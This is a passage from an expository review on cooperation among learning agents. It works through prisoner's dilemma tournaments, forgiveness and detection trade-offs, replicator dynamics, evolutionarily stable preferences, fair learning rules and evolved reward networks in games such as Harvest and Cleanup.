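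They then trained ten agents in Harvest, where five earned 0.5 points per apple and five earned 1.5. With the reward-angle penalty of McKee and colleagues, both groups fired their beams equally often, but the high earners spent more time knocked out of the game. Demir and colleagues conclude that the low earners were targeting the high earners because this narrowed the gap. With a penalty on unequal rewards instead, the low earners fell so far behind that they stopped moving, although the high earners had provoked neither response.

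The remedy is to rescale each agent's recent reward between its own lowest and highest so far, then compare the rescaled values. In the prison example, both players then score 0.67 for mutual cooperation, and a defector scores 1 against a cooperator's 0. In Harvest, this removed the targeting. Demir and colleagues also let agents share estimates of how others out of sight are doing, so no agent needs constant access to everyone's rewards. That works among agents trained together, but a selfish outsider could pass on false estimates.

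The agents differed in how much they earned and how much effect their actions had, but all of them could cooperate. The adjustment therefore corrects for unequal rewards but does not show an agent whether its partner had a chance to help.

#### One refusal, many situations

An agent can also misread a partner by generalising too far. *The Life Game*, by Cheng, Zuckerman and colleagues, considers two players that face a prisoner's dilemma and then a stag hunt. The first player won't risk cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma but would willingly cooperate in the stag hunt. If the second player retaliates for that defection in the stag hunt, the first retaliates in turn, and cooperation fails in a game where both wanted it.

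Their agent avoids this by grading games by how risky cooperation is. After a defection in a prisoner's dilemma, it stops cooperating in games that are as risky or riskier, but continues in safer ones such as the stag hunt. They tested it over 200 rounds against 48 programs written by students. By the end, it had classed 74.8% of them as never cooperative and 21.1% as cooperative only in the safer games. An agent that could only judge a partner cooperative or uncooperative would have classed that 21.1% as uncooperative too.

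### What the remedies cost

Forgiveness keeps a single accident from starting a long feud. After one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting on each other, averaging 2.5 points a round instead of 3, until another accident interrupts them. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* reports that a generous version, which sometimes cooperates after a defection, is more stable when moves can go wrong. If both players forgive a third of defections, the feud ends after two retaliations on average. A third is also the most they can safely forgive in the standard game. If a player forgives a share g of defections, a selfish partner that defects once and then cooperates earns 5 + 3g on average over the two rounds, which is more than the 6 from steady cooperation when g is above a third.

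In games without accidental defections, forgiveness may only lower an agent's score. Cheng and colleagues' unforgiving agent averaged 5.836 points a game, while versions that restored trust after one to four cooperative moves averaged between 5.689 and 5.757. Their games had no noise, and most of the student programs never cooperated, so forgiveness had few chances to restore cooperation.

Slower updates make the agent's judgement more accurate. An agent that allows one defection in ten rounds rejects a considerate partner in 8.6% of windows. If it allows five in fifty, the same proportion, the figure drops to 3.8%. But a partner with a clean record that turns selfish can now defect six times before the agent reacts, instead of twice. The longer window is therefore a poor choice if partners change often or strangers replace them without notice. Au and Nau accept a similar delay because their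 program had great difficulty restoring cooperation after a spell of mutual defection, so losing a few points to avoid one seemed worthwhile.

A floor on the weight keeps the agent from becoming completely selfish, so it can still show some goodwill to a partner that has improved. This could help with rules like Zhang and colleagues', in which the weight stays frozen during mutual defection. But in the standard prisoner's dilemma, a floor below 0.2 changes nothing, because the agent still defects on defectors, and a floor above 0.2 lets any defector exploit it. A floor is more useful in varied games, where a low one, like the extra 0.1 in Damer and Gini's rule, gives the partner something to respond to while reducing the agent's payoff only slightly.

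In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent can get a similar benefit by occasionally cooperating after mutual defection. The more generous program that Hilbe and colleagues tested did this 36% of the time. Across both generous programs, students' cooperation rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. Against a partner that always defects, the more generous program would cooperate in about 31% of rounds and earn 0.69 a round, while its partner would earn 2.23. The agent could limit this loss by offering to cooperate less often the longer its partner ignores the offers, but a considerate partner slow to respond would then get fewer chances.

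## What do adaptive weights gain and lose in a population?

An adaptive agent usually finishes slightly behind a selfish partner, because it loses points before it stops being considerate. It can still earn more than selfish agents on average, because it does far better with considerate partners. Whether it does depends on the mix of agents in the population.

### A tournament of three agents

Suppose agents meet at random in pairs and play 100 rounds of the standard prisoner's dilemma. Selfish agents always defect. Fixed altruists have a weight above 0.4 and always cooperate. Adaptive agents cooperate at first, need three rounds to recognise a defector, and defect against it from then on. The table shows what the agent in each row earns in a match.

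| Agent | Against a selfish agent | Against a fixed altruist | Against an adaptive agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 100 | 500 | 112 |
| Fixed altruist | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Adaptive | 97 | 300 | 300 |

The adaptive agent loses to the selfish one 97 to 112, but it would have earned only 3 points more by defecting from the start. Two adaptive agents earn 300 each when they meet.

Suppose a share x of the population is adaptive and the rest is selfish. Their average earnings are

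adaptive: 97(1 − x) + 300x = 97 + 203x

selfish: 100(1 − x) + 112x = 100 + 12x

If adaptive agents make up a share x of the population, they earn more than selfish agents when 191x > 3, or when x is above about 1.6%. If agents with higher earnings leave more copies of themselves, adaptive agents spread once they pass that share. In a population of 100, three of them are enough. Fixed altruists can never spread this way because they always earn less than selfish agents. If the altruists' share is x, they earn 300x and selfish agents earn 100 + 400x.

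The 1.6% depends on how quickly adaptive agents judge their partners. If they need k rounds and a match lasts n rounds, the share they need is

x > k / (2n − 3k)

If detecting a defector takes 20 rounds (k = 20), about as many games as Damer and Gini's particle filter needs to learn about a partner that doesn't change, the share of adaptive agents needed to beat selfish ones rises to 14%. With k = 3 and ten-round matches, it is 27%. If a match lasts no more than twice as long as it takes to detect a defector, selfish agents win even in a population that is almost entirely adaptive.

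### Altruists let defectors back in

Once the selfish agents are gone, adaptive agents and fixed altruists earn 300 in every match, so altruists that appear by mutation lose nothing and their share can rise or fall by chance. However, a selfish newcomer earns 500 against an altruist and only 112 against an adaptive agent. If the altruists' share is f, the newcomer earns 112 + 388f on average, which exceeds the 300 that everyone else earns once f passes about 48%.

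In the replicator equation, a standard model of evolution, each type's share of the population grows or shrinks according to how far its earnings are above or below the average. If a few selfish agents arrive when altruists make up 60% of the population, the selfish share climbs to about 12% and then falls. Altruists earn nothing from a selfish partner, while adaptive agents earn 97, so the invasion removes altruists faster than adaptive agents. By the time the selfish agents have disappeared, altruists are down to 35%, and chance can start to raise their share again.

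If altruists make up 90% of the population when the selfish agents arrive, the selfish share peaks at about 91%. Adaptive agents eventually recover and the altruists nearly vanish, but most of the population defects in the meantime. Adaptive agents therefore protect the altruists around them only while there are enough adaptive agents, and their earnings do not keep their numbers up when there are no selfish agents left to punish.

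### Cycles when weights are visible

Salahshour and Couzin's simulations show a similar cycle, although each individual keeps the same weight for life. The simulations start with 10,000 selfish individuals. Each plays one round with a random partner whose weight it knows, and about one newborn in a thousand gets a new weight, drawn at random between 0 and 1. With the other payoffs as usual, cooperation evolves only if R is above 4, where a constant weight can make an individual a conditional cooperator. Below 4, selfish individuals earn more than everyone else.

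The payoffs for R = 4.5 show why the population cycles. The conditional cooperator in this table has a weight of 0.15.

| Individual | Against a defector | Against a conditional cooperator | Against an unconditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Conditional cooperator | 1 | 2.63 | 4.5 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

A conditional cooperator among defectors loses nothing, because it recognises them before it moves. It doesn't face the 1.6% barrier, and as soon as two conditional cooperators meet, they earn more than the defectors around them. But they earn only 2.63 with each other, because they randomise and sometimes defect. They always cooperate with unconditional cooperators, which earn 4.5 and so spread. By the payoffs in the table, defectors start to spread once unconditional cooperators make up about 87% of the population, and continue until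 conditional cooperators again do better.

In this model, altruists earn more than conditional cooperators and displace them, whereas in the tournament altruists spread only by chance. The difference comes from the mixed equilibrium, since altruists would have no advantage if conditional cooperators settled on mutual cooperation with each other. Salahshour and Couzin report similar results when individuals choose their equilibrium in other ways.

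When individuals live on a grid and play only their four neighbours, the cycles are weaker and there are fewer defectors. Raising R makes unconditional cooperators more common, since defecting on them gains less. In smaller populations, one type can take over by chance, and long periods of high and low altruism alternate.

### What a visible weight does to a partner

In these simulations, an individual with a high weight benefits because others can see the weight and treat that individual better. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2023) reviews three decades of economic research on this effect. In the economic models too, people act on their preferences but reproduce according to their material payoffs. A preference is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone has it, a newcomer with a different preference earns less.

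One of Alger's examples is two people fishing in the same lake. Each chooses an effort and earns

payoff = (10 + k × partner's effort) × own effort − own effort²

with k = −0.5, because more fishing by one leaves less for the other. Two selfish people each choose an effort of 4 and earn 16. Suppose one of them is replaced by a spiteful person with an attitude of −0.5, who will accept a small loss to reduce the partner's catch. The spiteful person fishes harder. The selfish partner can see that this will happen and fishes less, so the spiteful person earns slightly more than 16.

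With k = 0.5, the same formula describes teamwork, where each person's effort makes the other's more productive. A considerate newcomer does better here because the selfish partner responds to the newcomer's extra effort by working harder. The table shows both cases.

| Game | Two selfish people, each | Newcomer with a selfish partner | The selfish partner | Two newcomers, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
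| Fishing, newcomer's attitude −0.5 | 16.00 | 16.02 | 14.98 | 14.81 |
| Teamwork, newcomer's attitude 0.33 | 44.44 | 44.63 | 46.49 | 46.88 |

The considerate newcomer earns less than its partner in the team game, just as the adaptive agent does in the tournament. It still spreads because it earns more than the 44.44 that selfish people get from each other. In this family of games, the stable weight on others is k/(2 − k), which is −0.2 in the fishing game and 0.33 in the team game. Evolution can therefore favour a constant, unconditional weight on others if partners can see it and the game rewards matching effort. The same weight would die out in the fishing game.

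The spread of a conditional attitude depends less on the type of game and on who meets whom than the spread of pure altruism or pure spite does. Sethi and Somanathan (2001), in *Preference evolution and reciprocity*, study people who put a negative weight on the payoffs of selfish partners and a positive weight on those of sufficiently altruistic ones. They prove that such people can invade a selfish population in a class of games where each player's payoff depends on its own action and on the group's total. This holds whether people meet at random or tend to meet others of their own type.

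All of this depends on partners responding to a preference they can see. When preferences are hidden and people meet at random, a newcomer's preference can't change how partners treat the newcomer, and only leads it to choose actions that earn it less. Alger describes a general proof that a selfish population then resists every newcomer whose preferences lead it to behave differently. Very small populations can be an exception, because a single newcomer makes up enough of the population to change how the others play.

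BFHU's *Cooperation Beats Selfishness More Often Than Scientists Thought* describes a recent study by Alexander Feigel and Alexandre Morozov in which cooperation spreads without kinship, reputation or repeated favours, as long as individuals respond differently to different opponents. This requires them to tell their opponents apart, so the result doesn't contradict the proof for hidden preferences.

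### Reciprocal agents against each other

Sethi and Somanathan's proof concerns reciprocal people entering a selfish population. They conjectured that fewer kinds of reciprocity would survive if the kinds had to compete with each other. *Competition among cooperators* (Danielson, 2002) tested this in simulated populations whose members had different reciprocal preferences and played a variety of games. Reciprocity was necessary for the best cooperative outcomes but didn't guarantee them. Some populations raced to what Danielson calls the "moral high ground", and some went through unstable cycles of preference change. Hierarchies formed in other populations because some cooperators exploited fellow cooperators.

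A hypothetical rule shows how a race toward higher weights and a hierarchy can arise together. Suppose each agent cooperates only with partners whose weight is at least as high as its own. In a population where everyone has a weight of 0.5, all pairs cooperate and earn 3 each. The others cooperate with a newcomer whose weight is 0.6, but it defects against them because their weights are lower, so it earns 5 and they earn 0. Its copies spread until most agents have a weight of 0.6, and then an agent with a weight of 0.7 can do the same to them.

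When agents with different standards meet, the pair earns 5 in total instead of 6, and the more demanding agent gets all 5. A designer who measured the average weight would think the population was becoming more considerate with each step, even as some of its members were exploited more.

The same concern applies to any group of adaptive agents from different developers. Two conditional cooperators can disagree about which partners deserve cooperation. This problem doesn't arise in the opening tournament because all the adaptive agents use the same rule.

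### Earning trust one move at a time

Most agents can't see a partner's weight, but they can learn about it from repeated play. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues put their Bayesian Reciprocator, which cares about partners it believes to be like itself, in a population of ten with selfish players and altruists. Each interaction is a new decision in which one player can give up a randomly drawn amount of its own payoff to give others a larger benefit. At each step of evolution, one player copies another, usually one with a high payoff, or occasionally switches to a random type.

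When 2.5% of moves were accidental, selfish players were the most common type if each pair met once or twice, and reciprocators were the most common if pairs met three or more times. In nine-round matches, reciprocators stayed ahead until about 30% of moves were accidental. They needed longer matches when accidents were more frequent, because each move was then weaker evidence about the partner. In the tournament formula, too, a larger k requires a larger n.

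Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also studied players who met only once but sometimes watched each other's interactions. Reciprocators won when enough interactions were public. They coped even when more than 20% of decisions led to accidental moves, but selfish players took over once errors in what observers saw reached 7.5%. Reciprocators assume that everyone has seen the same moves, which is still true after an accident but not after a perception error.

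The last tournament used the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, with 100 players and well-known strategies including tit-for-tat, an extortionate strategy, and win-stay-lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. Without reciprocators, the cooperative strategies failed when more than about 10% of moves were accidental. Reciprocators still won when accidental moves were two to three times as common. They also made cooperation possible when its benefits were smaller. The same agent did best whether players moved simultaneously or in turns, but the best simple strategy differed between the two.

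One reason may be that reciprocators exploit altruists. Suppose the adaptive agents in the opening tournament recognised an altruist after 80 rounds and defected against it for the last 20. They would earn 340 from that match and the altruist 240, so altruists could no longer spread by chance, and selfish newcomers would find no one to exploit. Exploiting generous partners, which many designers would consider a defect, therefore helps keep the population stable. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues found that reciprocators identify altruists slowly through their own matches and faster by watching them help players known to be selfish.

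The reciprocators had an advantage they wouldn't have outside the simulations. Their initial beliefs included every type of player in the tournament, so they never met one they couldn't recognise. The simple strategies they faced also remembered only the last round, so none could build up a good record over many rounds and then exploit it.

### Partners that learn

The selfish agents in the opening tournament never stop defecting, so an adaptive agent can only limit its losses against them. A selfish partner that learns might start to cooperate if cooperating earned it more. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2022) studies populations in which learning rules compete.

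Each player has a strategy that sets its chance of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. Occasionally, the player tries a slightly different strategy and decides whether to keep it. A selfish learner keeps the new strategy if it raises the learner's own payoff. Under the alternative rule, fairness-mediated team learning, the learner usually keeps a strategy that raises the players' total payoff when their payoffs are close, or one that narrows the gap when they are far apart.

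The fair learner uses a kind of adaptive weight. It moves away from maximising the total, which is the same as having a fixed weight of 0.5, as the gap between the players' payoffs grows. Like the agent of Zhang and colleagues, it responds to a difference in earnings and doesn't estimate its partner's motives. Unlike that agent, it goes back to maximising the total when both players defect, because their payoffs are then equal.

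McAvoy and colleagues tested the rules in a game where a player can give up 1 point to give its partner 2. Only about 6% of pairs of selfish learners ended up cooperating. When one of the two was a fair learner, most pairs cooperated, even if both players began by always defecting. In that case, the fair learner first cooperates occasionally, which slightly lowers its payoff. It then finds strategies that cooperate more after the partner has cooperated. Cooperating now earns the selfish learner more than defecting, so it starts to cooperate too.

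Whether the fair rule spreads depends on how long pairs learn before selection acts. If selection acted after fewer than about 20 learning steps, the selfish rule won because its early gains had not yet disappeared. Between 20 and 60 steps, whichever rule was already common stayed common. After about 60 steps, the fair rule spread even when it started at 0.1% of the population. It did better when rare than the adaptive agents in the tournament, which never gain from being rare, because it turned its selfish partners into cooperators.

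Both parts of the fair rule were necessary. A learner that aimed only for the highest total tended to cooperate unconditionally, and its selfish partner took advantage. Pairs with a learner that aimed only for equality earned equal but low payoffs. The fair rule failed to take over in two kinds of games where players do best by taking turns. Selfish pairs in those games already reached the highest total, although one player often got more of it. Evolution in the model responds only to average earnings, so a fairer division gave the fair rule no advantage.

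### Who meets whom

So far, agents have met at random. If considerate agents mostly meet each other, they don't need to see or learn a partner's weight. Biologists and economists measure this tendency with relatedness r, the extra chance, compared with random matching, that a rare newcomer meets another of its own kind.

If everyone cooperates in the standard prisoner's dilemma, a newcomer that always defects earns 5 from a cooperator and 1 from its own kind. With relatedness r, the chance that it meets its own kind, it earns 5 − 4r on average, which is less than the 3 that cooperators earn from each other when r is above 0.5. A newcomer that defects only rarely is harder to keep out. Each defection against a cooperator gains it 2 points and costs its partner 3, so it loses by defecting only if r × 3 > 2, or r above 0.67. This is also the attitude at which an agent starts to cooperate with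 cooperators, so relatedness affects which agents survive in the same way that attitude affects what an agent prefers.

When preferences are hidden, Alger reports that the stable preference is one called *Homo moralis*. A person with this preference maximises

(1 − r) × own payoff + r × own payoff if the partner did the same

At r = 0, this person is selfish. In many games, someone with an attitude equal to r behaves the same way, but the two can differ in a stag hunt, where altruists can get stuck in an equilibrium in which they hunt stag only some of the time. Newcomers who always hunt stag then earn more. When preferences are visible, the stable attitude is above r in games like teamwork and below r in games like the lake.

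*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) showed how much it matters which learning agents are matched together. The study trained 50 agents in groups of five on versions of Cleanup and Harvest. Each agent had a small reward network that turned every player's recent rewards into an extra reward for that agent. The agents learned their policies during play, while the reward networks evolved.

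At first, each agent had its own reward network, the networks evolved according to their agents' earnings, and groups formed at random. In Cleanup, these agents did no better than agents without a reward network, which collected almost nothing. In Harvest, they did only moderately better. Wang and colleagues say this happened because the networks tended to become selfish, as the theory predicts for random matching.

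Grouping agents by how cooperative each had recently been, so that cleaners played with cleaners and free riders with free riders, produced very high rewards in both games, but only when the agents also had reward networks. This grouping also required an honest, up-to-date measure of every agent's cooperation, which agents usually can't get.

The third version needed no such measure. In each episode, the program drew one reward network from a separate population and gave it to all five players. The players' policies still evolved according to individual earnings, but the reward network evolved according to the group's total. These randomly formed groups did as well as the sorted ones, and as well as agents from earlier research with a hand-designed dislike of inequality.

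The two games produced different networks. In Cleanup, agents only needed to find other agents' rewards rewarding, much as they would with a fixed positive weight. In Harvest, the two parts of the network had large weights of opposite sign. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents there also needed to keep others from taking too many apples.

Sharing a reward network this way is like setting r to 1, since an agent with a selfish network meets only agents with the same one. A selfish network then lowers its own score, because all five players strip the orchard or leave the river dirty. A company could share a network among agents it trains and runs together, but not where other developers' agents can join, because a selfish newcomer would bring its own reward network and meet partners that still had the considerate one.
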